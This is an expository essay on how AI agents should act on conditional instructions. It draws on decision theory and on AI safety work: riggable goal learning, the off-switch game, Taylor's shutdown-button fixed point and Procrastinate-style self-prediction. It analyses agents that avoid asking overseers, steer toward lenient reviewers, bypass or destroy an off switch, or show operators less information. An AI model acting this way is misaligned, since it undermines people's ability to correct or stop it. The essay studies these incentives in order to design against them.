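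Subjectivists say that what people ought to do depends on what they know. They reject the two original conditionals and accept only "if we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". A programmer could implement this version directly, but the subjectivist view makes advice hard to explain. Someone who knows that the miners are in A can tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." This adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers, even though the rescuers drew the right conclusion from their own evidence.

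Giving "ought" two meanings, one for the agent's evidence and one for all the facts, doesn't solve this. Suppose the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about the water. If both shafts stay open, a clay wall will collapse and seal shaft A, and all the water will flood B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft. The adviser can say, "You ought to block A, because that will save nine." Blocking A is neither the best action on the rescuers' evidence nor the best given all the facts.

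The same ambiguity arises in instructions to machines. "Deploy the update if it is safe" could mean safe given what the agent knows, safe given what its operator knows, or actually safe. If the operator has information that the agent lacks, the agent may follow the first meaning perfectly and still deploy an update that the operator would have forbidden.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to reject modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". On their account, "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" describes what to do given the information that they are in A. That information changes how the options rank. The conditional can therefore be true, and the miners can be in A, even when it is not true that the rescuers ought to block A. They argue that modus ponens still works in most ordinary uses.

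Other philosophers dispute whether modus ponens is the problem. In *What we know and what to do*, Charlow (2011) agrees that modus ponens fails here, but shows that essentially the same puzzle arises in leading theories of conditionals that already reject it. On his account, what people know determines whether a value, such as saving all ten miners, can count as a reason for an action. Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that an adequate solution can keep modus ponens.

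In *Should you rescue the miners?*, Schwarz points out a different fault in many of the proposed theories. They imply that the rescuers ought to save all ten miners, which some available action would do, but the rescuers don't know which action. Schwarz compares this to a safe whose combination you don't know. You can't be obliged to open it, even though you could physically enter the right digits. A planner makes a similar error if it chooses the best outcome that some action could produce and only then looks for the action.

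Most of these philosophers agree that an unknown fact can't guide an action, and this matters more to a designer than their disagreement about logic. Branching utility is consistent with this because it averages over both branches, so it favours blocking neither shaft. But the designer has to define the utility of every action the agent might take, including those that neither branch mentions.

### Weighting, thresholds and waiting

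An agent that is unsure whether its condition holds commonly follows one of three rules: average over the branches, act once the probability of the condition passes a fixed threshold, or wait and find out. The approval example shows how they differ. Suppose the agent receives a message that reads "approved" but isn't sure that it refers to this job. As before, running an approved job is worth 10 and stopping after a refusal is worth 4. In addition, running a refused job is worth −50 and stopping an approved job is worth 0.

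If $p$ is the probability that the operator approved this job, an agent that weights the branches runs it when

$$10p - 50(1-p) > 4(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 0.84. So in a choice between two actions, weighting also produces a threshold, but one that depends on what is at stake. If running a refused job were worth −500, the threshold would rise to about 0.98. In the miners case, it pays to block shaft A only if the probability that the miners are there is above 0.9.

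Suppose the agent handles 1,000 jobs. The probability of approval is 0.99 for 600 of them, 0.9 for 300 and 0.5 for 100. Asking the operator always determines whether a job is approved, but the delay reduces the job's value by 1. A false alarm is an approved job that the agent stops.

| Rule | False alarms | Refused jobs run | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the branches, never ask | 50 | 36 | 7,040 |
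| Run only above 0.95, never ask | 320 | 6 | 5,960 |
| Always ask first | 0 | 0 | 8,484 |
| Ask only when the answer is worth the delay | 0 | 6 | **8,760** |

The fixed threshold prevents 30 unauthorised jobs but causes 270 additional false alarms, which outweigh the benefit with these values. The weighting agent does better, but it relies on its own estimate of how bad an unauthorised job is. If it wrongly values such a job at −5 instead of −50, it will also run the jobs whose probability is 0.5. It then runs 86 refused jobs, and its total falls to 4,840, which is worse than the fixed threshold. Designers may reasonably prefer a threshold if they trust the agent's probabilities more than its values, or if they think an operator's refusal should carry more weight than the damage it prevents.

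The last row of the table combines weighting with waiting. When a delay subtracts 1, the agent should ask if the probability of approval is between 0.1 and about 0.98. It should stop without asking if the probability is lower, and run the job if it is higher. If a delay subtracted 6, the range would shrink to between 0.6 and about 0.89, and none of these jobs would fall in it. An agent that always asked would then get only 3,484, about half of what it would get by weighting the branches. If a delay subtracted more than about 8.4, asking would never be worthwhile.

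### Conditions settled after the agent must act

Sometimes the agent must decide whether to act before the condition is settled. Suppose an agent has been told to book a flight if its client confirms, but the cheap fare ends tonight and the client will answer tomorrow. The client will confirm with probability 0.6.

| Choice tonight | Client confirms | Client declines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
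| Ordinary ticket | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Refundable ticket | 7 | −1 | **3.8** |
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buying the refundable ticket is like blocking neither shaft, because it isn't the best choice in either branch, but it is the best on average. It stays the best on average for any probability of confirmation between 0.125 and 0.75. If an agent's threshold rule only decides whether to book an ordinary ticket, the agent will never consider the refundable one.

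Acting early can also give the agent a motive to influence whether the condition is met. An agent that has bought an ordinary ticket is 20 better off if the client confirms. The difference is 8 with a refundable ticket and zero with no ticket. So the more an agent commits before the client answers, the more it gains from pressing the client for the answer it prepared for. A designer may therefore want the agent to hedge even when hedging gives a slightly lower average.

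### Agents that avoid the answer

An agent that waits to find out whether a condition holds may also be able to influence the answer. The post *Cake or death* illustrates this problem, and Armstrong's 2015 paper analyzes it in detail. In the example, an agent considers it equally likely that its goal should be to bake cakes or to cause deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is the right goal and 0 otherwise, and deaths are valued the same way. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask its programmer which goal is right, without losing any value by asking.

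Suppose the agent judges its later actions by its present goal, which gives half weight to cakes and half to deaths. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, half the time it hears "cake" and bakes one, worth 0.5, and half the time it hears "death" and causes three, worth 1.5. Asking is worth only 1 on average, so it doesn't ask. Designers can fix this by having the agent judge each outcome by the goal it would have in that outcome. Asking is then worth 2 on average, because the agent gets 1 after "cake" and 3 after "death".

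This is not enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows the programmer would say "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will value only cakes and get 1. If it doesn't, its goal will stay divided and three deaths will be worth 1.5. So it causes three deaths without asking, even though it knows what the programmer would say.

Armstrong models his remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, on a rule for ordinary beliefs. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already believe it today. Likewise, no action should change the agent's *expected* probability that a goal is right. If the agent knows that the programmer would say "cake", it must already value only cakes, so it has no reason to avoid the question.

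### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have if the agent pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is. The definitions cover any number of possible goals, but they are simpler for a conditional objective with only two. Let $q(h)$ be the probability that the process assigns to C after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations.

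As with the events used in indifference methods, a process is unriggable if the average of $q(h)$ doesn't depend on the agent's policy. For every partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, q(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent can still learn a great deal, and $q$ may end up at 0 or 1.

A process is uninfluenceable if its conclusions are beliefs about facts that the agent doesn't control. There must be a function $\eta$ that gives the probability of C in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

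$$q(h) = \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h)\, \eta(\mu).$$

The agent's actions affect what it learns about the environment, but not which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent can't expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

In the paper's main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor goal. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

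| What the child believes | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

**Steering the conclusion.** In the third case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother because the banker goal earns more. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a similar situation where a hundred people would answer "cake" and one "death". An agent that can cause deaths more easily than it can bake cakes does best by asking the person who would answer "death". In practice, an agent that needs approval could steer the conclusion by choosing a reviewer who approves everything.

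**Refusing to learn.** Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid version of the example, with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other and a parent at each end. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them, so its goal stays half banker and half doctor. Under that mixed goal, going straight for the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor goal, which the agent can predict either parent would give it, the same choice is worth −0.1. An agent that acted on the answer it would have received would take the stethoscope, which is worth 0.9 under the doctor goal.

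A threshold rule can cause the same behaviour in an agent whose beliefs are honest. Suppose the rule says to pursue G whenever the probability of C is above 0.95, and the agent puts it at 0.96. The agent could find out for certain whether C is true without using any time or resources. If it doesn't check, it will certainly pursue G, but if it checks, it will pursue G with probability 0.96. If it scores higher under G than under D, and the score doesn't depend on whether C is true, it has a reason not to check. Under weighting, checking can't lower the agent's expected score, because the agent can still act as it would have without checking.

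**Choosing a dominated action.** In a variant of the earlier example, the child still expects the mother to say "banker" and the father to say "doctor", but asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under either goal.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker goal | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor goal | 0 | 1 |
| Score under the goal the child ends up with | **9** | 1 |

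Asking the father is better by 1 whichever goal is right, but the child asks the mother. In the grid version, an agent with the same beliefs walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, and gets 9.5. An agent that took her answer as given would go directly to the money and get 9.9.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never chooses an option that is certain to be worse under every goal it might learn. They also prove that every riggable process either leads to such a choice already or would do so under some reassignment of goals to its conclusions.

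### Why an unriggable process can still fail

Even an unriggable process allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The swap leaves the probability of ending up with the goal "white wins" at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still swaps the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

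In the grid example, when the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It calculates an expected score of 5.2 for asking him and 5.0 for asking the mother. If the designer meant the mother's answer to count, the agent's true expected score is 2.45, because it often pursues the wrong career when the parents disagree.

Armstrong had found a related gap in his rule for cake and death. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and will learn which is which before it acts. While its goal is divided, it expects a score of 1.5. If it hears that "the right goal is the hard one", it can expect only 1, so it would rather not hear this. Hearing this doesn't violate the rule, because the probability that cake is right remains one half. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule to require that no action may change the expected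 probability of a goal *given any particular fact*. Swapping the goals in the chess example breaks the stronger rule because, given heads, it changes the probability of "white wins" from 1 to 0.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has the same expected goal after each history as some uninfluenceable process defined over a larger set of environments. Two processes with the same expected goals have the same optimal behaviour, so the equivalent process doesn't stop the chess agent from losing on purpose. The equivalent process can also have strange goals that nobody intended. For example, when the parents' answers are independent, one such process gives the world where both would say "banker" a goal of one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. An uninfluenceable process learns about something outside the agent's control,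 but the designer still has to make sure that this is the right thing to learn about.

A designer can make any process uninfluenceable by using the conclusion it would have reached under a fixed default policy, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's work on indifference. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a goal in an envelope. If the agent is told to follow what somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can learn the goal but not change it. If it is told to follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it is told to follow what *would* have been in the envelope had nobody turned it on, it again can't change the goal, because a message it writes is no evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

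As before, people lose some control over the goal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers of an unriggable one must decide a great deal in advance.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to want the operator's honest decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action worth $U$ to the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

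Suppose $U$ is 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the human knows the value of $U$ and decides rationally, waiting is worth 7, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone. In general, its gain from waiting over its next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\bigr\}.$$

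This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both good and bad values of $U$ possible.

An agent that can't learn anything more about its goal can replace its uncertainty with an average and behave the same way. The off switch changes this because the human's decision is evidence about $U$. If the robot instead treated the decision as a random event unrelated to $U$, waiting would never be better than the better of its other two options. For the same reason, the robot gains nothing from approval it gets by pressuring the human, provided it understands that such approval is weak evidence about $U$. $U$ is a fact about the human that the robot can discover but not change, so learning about it is uninfluenceable.

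The robot's reason to wait depends on how reliable the human is. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting in the example is worth 7 − 10$e$, so the robot will bypass the human if $e$ is above 0.3. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it will bypass a human who errs more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which the human errs less often when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. They think bypassing the human is sometimes appropriate. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

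The trade-off is more worrying when the robot is wrongly confident, as with the sign error in Carey's example. A robot that is certain of $U$ defers only if it believes the human never errs. Confident robots therefore have the least incentive to defer, even though a confident robot with the wrong goal is the one people most need to switch off.

### When each side has private information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human and a shared payoff. In its main example, an AI helps a human delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has was written for 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely,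 and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The average value across both versions is 1.

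The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. When asked, the human then knows that the code is modern and allows it only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares, and in one of the four cases this leads to a small loss that the human could have prevented.

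Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always defers if the human sees only the first digit. If the human sees the full version number, the AI does best to run one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff then rises from 1 to 4/3, but it would rise only to 7/6 if the AI still always deferred. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less.

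In the first example, the AI has no reason to bypass the human if it can tell the human which type of code it has. The human can then make the right decision in all four cases, and the average is 2. More generally, the AI can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. But partial communication can make matters worse. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

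These results assume that asking does not itself lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original game's main results also depend on this assumption. In the example where the robot gains 3 by waiting, it will act without asking if the delay lowers the payoff by more than 3.

The human in these games also understands why the AI asks, but a busy operator may consider only what they already know. Garber and colleagues find that the AI can still have reason to bypass such an operator, and that giving the operator more information can lower the payoff for both. An AI that can choose what the operator sees may then have an incentive to show them less, even though it is trying to do exactly what they want.

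## Conditions about what the agent itself will do later

Suppose an operator tells an agent, "If you will use the network for this job, save bandwidth; otherwise, finish fast." The agent cannot look up whether this condition holds, because that depends on its own plan. But the best plan depends on which goal applies, so the instruction is circular.

A plan is self-consistent if it is best under the goal that applies if the agent carries out that very plan. Let $g(\pi)$ be the goal that applies when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and let $U_{g(\pi)}$ be the utility function for that goal. Then $\pi$ is self-consistent if, for every alternative $\pi'$,

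$$U_{g(\pi)}(\pi) \ge U_{g(\pi)}(\pi').$$

The goal stays fixed in this comparison, even though switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ might change which goal applies.

### No consistent plan, or two

Suppose the job takes ten minutes and five gigabytes of data over the network, or an hour and no data offline. If the agent plans to use the network, its goal is to save bandwidth, so it would do better offline. If it plans to work offline, its goal is to finish fast, so it would do better on the network. Neither plan is self-consistent, and an agent that kept revising its plan to suit its current goal would never settle on one.

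Swapping the goals gives "If you will use the network, finish fast, otherwise save bandwidth." Both plans are now self-consistent, and the instruction gives the agent no way to choose between them.

Branching utility does influence which plan the agent chooses, because it scores each plan by the goal that comes with it. If finishing fast is worth 10 and saving bandwidth is worth 6, the agent with the swapped instruction uses the network because that plan scores higher. Under the original instruction, both plans score 0 because each fails at the goal it triggers.

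Most people would take the original instruction to mean that the agent should use the network sparingly if it uses it at all, and the operator probably meant this too. On this reading, the agent compares network plans only with each other, and offline plans only with each other. If the agent can also compress the data and send one gigabyte in twenty minutes, that is the best network plan, and the hour of offline work is the best offline plan. This weaker test removes the contradiction, but the operator still has to say whether the agent should use the network.

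### Taylor's fixed point

Another response is to let the agent randomise. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. It describes an agent that pursues a goal but ignores any effect its actions have through a chosen channel, such as a shutdown button. Taylor compares this method to indifference methods, though it adds no compensation to either branch.

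Let $d$ be the probabilities with which the agent takes its various actions, $B$ the state of the button, and $C$ the outcome. To score an alternative set of probabilities $d'$, the agent calculates

$$v_d(d') = E[U(C)],$$

where it draws $A$ from $d$, $A'$ from $d'$, $B$ from $P(B \mid do(A))$ and $C$ from $P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$. In other words, it uses its actual behaviour $d$ to work out whether somebody presses the button, and then scores a different action with that button state imposed. The "do" marks something set from outside, as in an experiment, from which the agent draws no inferences. The behaviour $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ has a higher $v_d(d')$. This is self-consistency with random mixtures of actions allowed.

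In Taylor's main example, the agent can take four actions. It scores one point per paperclip if the button is not pressed, and points for shutting down if the button is pressed.

| Action | Resulting button state | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down immediately | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| 3. Make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
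| 4. Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An agent with ordinary branching utility scores each action in the button state that the action produces. The four scores are 0, 5, 0 and 9, so the agent destroys the button.

Under Taylor's rule, no single action is consistent. Actions 1 and 4 leave the button unpressed, but action 3 scores highest when the button is unpressed. Actions 2 and 3 result in a pressed button, but action 1 scores highest when the button is pressed.

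Let $q$ be the probability that the button is pressed. The four actions score $10q$, $5q$, $10(1-q)$ and $9(1-q)$. If the agent takes actions 1 and 3 with equal probability, $q$ is one half, because only action 3 leads to a press. The scores are then 5, 2.5, 5 and 4.5. No action scores higher than the two in the mix, so the mix is consistent.

It is also the only solution. If $q$ were above one half, action 1 alone would be best, but always taking action 1 makes $q$ zero. If $q$ were below one half, action 3 alone would be best, but always taking action 3 makes $q$ one.

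Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a solution always exists. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded and convex region a set of points in the same region. Here the points are the agent's possible mixes of actions, and the rule assigns to each mix $d$ every mix that scores highest when $d$ determines the button. The theorem requires three things of these sets:

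- None is empty. Some mix always scores highest.
- Each is convex. A blend of two highest-scoring mixes scores just as high.
- The rule has a closed graph. If a series of mixes approaches $d$, and a best reply to each approaches $d'$, then $d'$ is a best reply to $d$. This holds because the scores change continuously with $d$.

Some mix therefore belongs to its own set, which means it is a best reply to itself. If the agent could not randomise, the region would consist of four separate points, so it would not be convex and the theorem would not apply.

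The theorem does not guarantee a *unique* solution. With the earlier values of 10 and 6, and only the two original plans, the swapped network instruction has three solutions, in which the agent always uses the network, never uses it, or uses it with probability 3/8. So randomising gives the agent a solution when no deterministic one exists, but doesn't help it choose when there are two.

### Whether randomising is acceptable

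The even mix has a calculated score of 5, but the agent always scores 0, because nobody presses the button when it shuts down and somebody always does when it makes ten paperclips. A comment under Taylor's post gives a simpler case. The agent picks 0 or 1, an antagonist sees the choice and copies it, and the agent scores a point only if the two numbers differ. Tossing a fair coin has a calculated score of one half, but the agent never gets the point.

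The original network instruction has the same structure. Its solution is for the agent to use the network with probability 5/8. Whether or not the agent ends up using the network, it fails at the goal that then applies.

For a shutdown button, the mix has the property Taylor wanted, since the agent never presses or destroys the button. But half the time the agent does no work. It also has no reason to keep to the exact odds, because both actions score the same at those odds. If it recalculated after drawing an action, it would prefer the other one. The designer therefore has to make it stick to both the odds and the draw.

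For everyday instructions, it seems better to treat the lack of a self-consistent plan as a mistake in the instruction. An agent that can list its plans can test each one for self-consistency and ask the operator what they meant if none passes or several do. The corrigibility transformation avoids the circularity differently, by scoring actions as if a later choice were already made.

Solutions also become hard to find once a job has several steps. In Taylor's longer example, the agent has ten steps, and people press the button once it has made eight paperclips. The agent scores one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and one point for each step it spends shut down if somebody does. Taylor proposed making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then stopping, which has a calculated score of 5.

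A reply showed that this isn't a solution. If somebody presses the button half the time, the agent could make eight paperclips, look at the button, and make two more if nobody had pressed it, for an average of 6. Later in the discussion, a commenter worked out a different mix, in which the agent shuts down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise keeps working until somebody presses the button. The calculated score is about 5.6, but the actual average is about 1.1.

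### Ignoring the button and ignoring evidence about it

Another comment describes a drawback of imposing the button state from outside. The agent sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody will press the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if somebody presses the button, a staple is worth 2 if nobody does, and anything else is worth nothing. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which would be worth 2.5 on average. But Taylor's formula draws the button state separately from the coin the agent saw, so it scores this policy at 1.25. Always making paperclips scores 1.5, so the agent ignores the coin and always makes a paperclip.

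For the same reason, an agent that saw staff walking towards the button would not prepare for shutdown. The agent has no incentive to influence the button in this example. It loses value only because it cannot use genuine evidence about what will happen.

Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a simpler variant, in which the agent calculates the probability of a press from a preset distribution of actions instead of its own. This removes the circularity, so the agent does not need to randomise. Taylor replied that the preset distribution may poorly reflect what happens in practice. If random actions would never lead people to press the button, the agent will be confident that nobody will, and won't use any resources on checking.

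According to a later comment, Armstrong's variant also rewards managing the news, like the coin and mechanical arm of Soares and colleagues. The agent can enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. Because Armstrong's variant infers the outcome from the button state, an unpressed button then implies that the agent won. Taylor's formula imposes the button state without inferring anything from it, so the agent gains nothing from the lottery trick, but for the same reason the formula also ignores honest evidence.

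### Professor Procrastinate

In the examples so far, the agent chooses a whole plan at once. When the condition depends on a separate choice the agent will make tomorrow, the agent can either predict that choice or treat it as still open.

Holly Smith noted in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (1976, published under the name Goldman) that moral theories typically assess only what someone should do now. But present duties often depend on future acts. For example, a teacher may have a duty to prepare a list of essay topics on Tuesday, although preparing the list has no value in itself.

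Smith later devised the case that philosophers call Professor Procrastinate, which many know from a version by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a graduate student who asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. The professor can write it, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to.

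Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on this duty would produce the worst outcome. Some possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a conditional duty to decline if she won't write. Together, these duties have the form of a conditional objective with a fallback, where the condition is what the agent will do later.

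Actualism has the opposite weakness, because it lets bad dispositions excuse bad acts. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but actualism implies that he should kill one today. An AI agent that reasoned this way could justify a small breach of its instructions by predicting that it would otherwise commit a larger one.

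Jackson and Pargetter accept that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that she ought to agree and then write. She can't do both, but they argue that she can still do everything she ought to do. She ought to decline only because she wouldn't write if she agreed, so if she did agree and write, it would be false that she ought to decline. This resembles the swapped network instruction, since each course is right if she would follow it.

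*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) objects that the argument fails if it is only very likely that she won't write. Even if she does write, she still ought to have declined, because it was very likely beforehand that she wouldn't. The post concludes that she simply ought to decline, and that "agree and write" describes a desirable sequence but not an act she can now have a reason to perform.

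Once the outcomes are given values, the answer depends on how likely she is to follow through. If the first-rate job is worth 10, the second-rate job 6 and no job 0, agreeing is better on average only if she is more than 60% likely to write. *Probabilism* also looks for a position between actualism and possibilism that suits an open future, in which nothing yet settles what a person would freely do.

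### Which of its choices an agent may predict

Predicting one's own conduct causes trouble when one can control that conduct now. In another of Smith's cases, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Her best option is to stay in her lane at the same speed. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt traffic, and the disruption would be worse if she didn't accelerate. If she accelerated without changing lanes, she would hit the truck. But she is going to change lanes without accelerating.

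Given that a driver behind a truck won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane, and given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her lane and hits the truck. A machine with separate controllers for speed and steering could make the same mistake if each controller treated the other's output as a forecast.

Securitists, who take a position between actualists and possibilists, treat a fact about what someone will do as given only if the person does not now have a certain kind of control over it. Jones can now control both her speed and her lane, so neither should count as given. Procrastinate may be unable to determine today what she will do next week, whatever she intends now.

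This is useful for designing agents because a designer can often give an agent control over a later step. An agent that can schedule a backup now, and cannot cancel it later, can treat the backup as part of today's plan. If tomorrow's step depends on a new session that may not follow today's notes, the agent has to predict whether that step will happen.

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, discusses when people may rely on predictions about their own actions. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people deciding whether to choose an option should not consider how likely they are to choose it. Someone wondering whether to get up learns nothing useful from "I will probably stay in bed", because they can make that prediction false by getting up. White accepts the argument but notes that it applies only to the choice someone is making now, so they can still consider how they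 will probably respond to a later situation.

An agent whose instructions depend on what it will do later should predict its later action separately for each option it has today. For example, an agent might be told to warn users today if it is going to delete their files tomorrow. Suppose warning and then deleting is worth 5, warning and keeping the files 2, keeping them without a warning 3, and deleting them without a warning −20. If the agent predicts that it will keep the files, it gives no warning, and tomorrow it keeps them because the users weren't warned. If it predicts that it will delete them, it warns the users and then deletes them. Either prediction comes true if the agent acts on it. If the agent instead predicts what it would do tomorrow after each of today's options, it finds that warning leads to 5 and not warning leads to 3, so it warns.

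This doesn't help when today's choice is only evidence about the later one. In a variation by Schwarz, Procrastinate has to make a phone call, either now or later, and would rather play a computer game. If he is about to call now, his future self would probably call too, so he might as well play. But if he is about to play now, his future self will probably play too, so he should call now. As with the original network instruction, leaning towards either choice makes the other look better.

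Schwarz notes that only causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects, leads to such instability. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what is likely given that the person does it. If Procrastinate plays now, he will probably never call, so on that theory he should call now.

### Predictions as excuses

The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects to a wider range of self-predictions. He holds that when it is up to someone what they will do, they evade a decision they should be making if they look at evidence about what they will do. White disagrees, and holds that if you expect to be cruel to your mother on the phone, you may reasonably send her an email on Mother's Day instead of calling. You still accept that you would be responsible for any cruel words, but you recognise that you may not keep a resolution you make now.

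However, White thinks people sometimes use predictions about their own behavior as excuses. A friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret, trusting him to keep it. Pierre expects to reveal it eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will make him popular. If he is right about himself, this may be better than revealing it later for nothing. White objects that popularity isn't a good enough reason to betray a friend, even if Pierre is too weak to keep the secret forever.

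White states the difference as a constraint on reasons. Suppose A is the ideal course, B is the second-best course, and C is a failed attempt at A. A person who expects to end up with C if they attempt A may choose B instead, but only if the reasons for choosing B are strong enough without counting any that also favour B over A. Sparing your mother's feelings can justify sending her an email, because it is no reason to prefer an email to a kind phone call. Popularity doesn't count in favour of betraying someone, since it is a reason to prefer betrayal to loyalty.

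This rule would be valuable in an AI agent. It would let an agent that expects to make mistakes late in a long job save extra backups, because a flawless run would also protect the data. But if an agent expects to exceed its budget by the end of the month, the rule would not let it use that as a reason to buy things today that the budget was meant to prevent.

But White acknowledges that the constraint would have no effect if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness, because the reasons could not genuinely conflict. A similar problem arises for an agent that combines everything into one utility number. Its designer would have to keep the reasons separate, or state directly which benefits the agent must disregard when it expects to fail.

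White is less certain about a related case. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps an almost full pack of cigarettes, because she will probably relapse and the pack would then save her ten dollars. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, so the constraint allows it, but keeping the pack makes a relapse more likely. White suggests that when people consider a step that makes success more likely, they should perhaps give less weight to what they would lose if they failed. White leaves open whether expected value already explains what is wrong with Patty's reasoning.

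### When "what if I did X?" has no answer

Every test of self-consistency compares the chosen plan with plans the agent will not carry out. An agent that knows its own behaviour too well may be unable to make that comparison. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose it is certain that it will take the five. The probability that it takes the ten is then zero, and the expected value of taking the ten is

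$$E[U \mid \text{ten}] = \frac{\sum_u u\,P(U = u \text{ and ten})}{P(\text{ten})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

So the formula gives no answer, even though the ten-dollar bill is obviously worth more.

Elementary logic gives a useless answer because it applies the implication reading to the agent's own choice. If the agent takes the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true just because its first half is false.

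*Embedded Agency* shows how reasoning about its own actions can lead an agent astray when it chooses between $5 and $10. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each action would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

Suppose a proof of that statement existed. The agent would find it, take the five and get 5, so the part about the five would be true. The part about the ten would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten and an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

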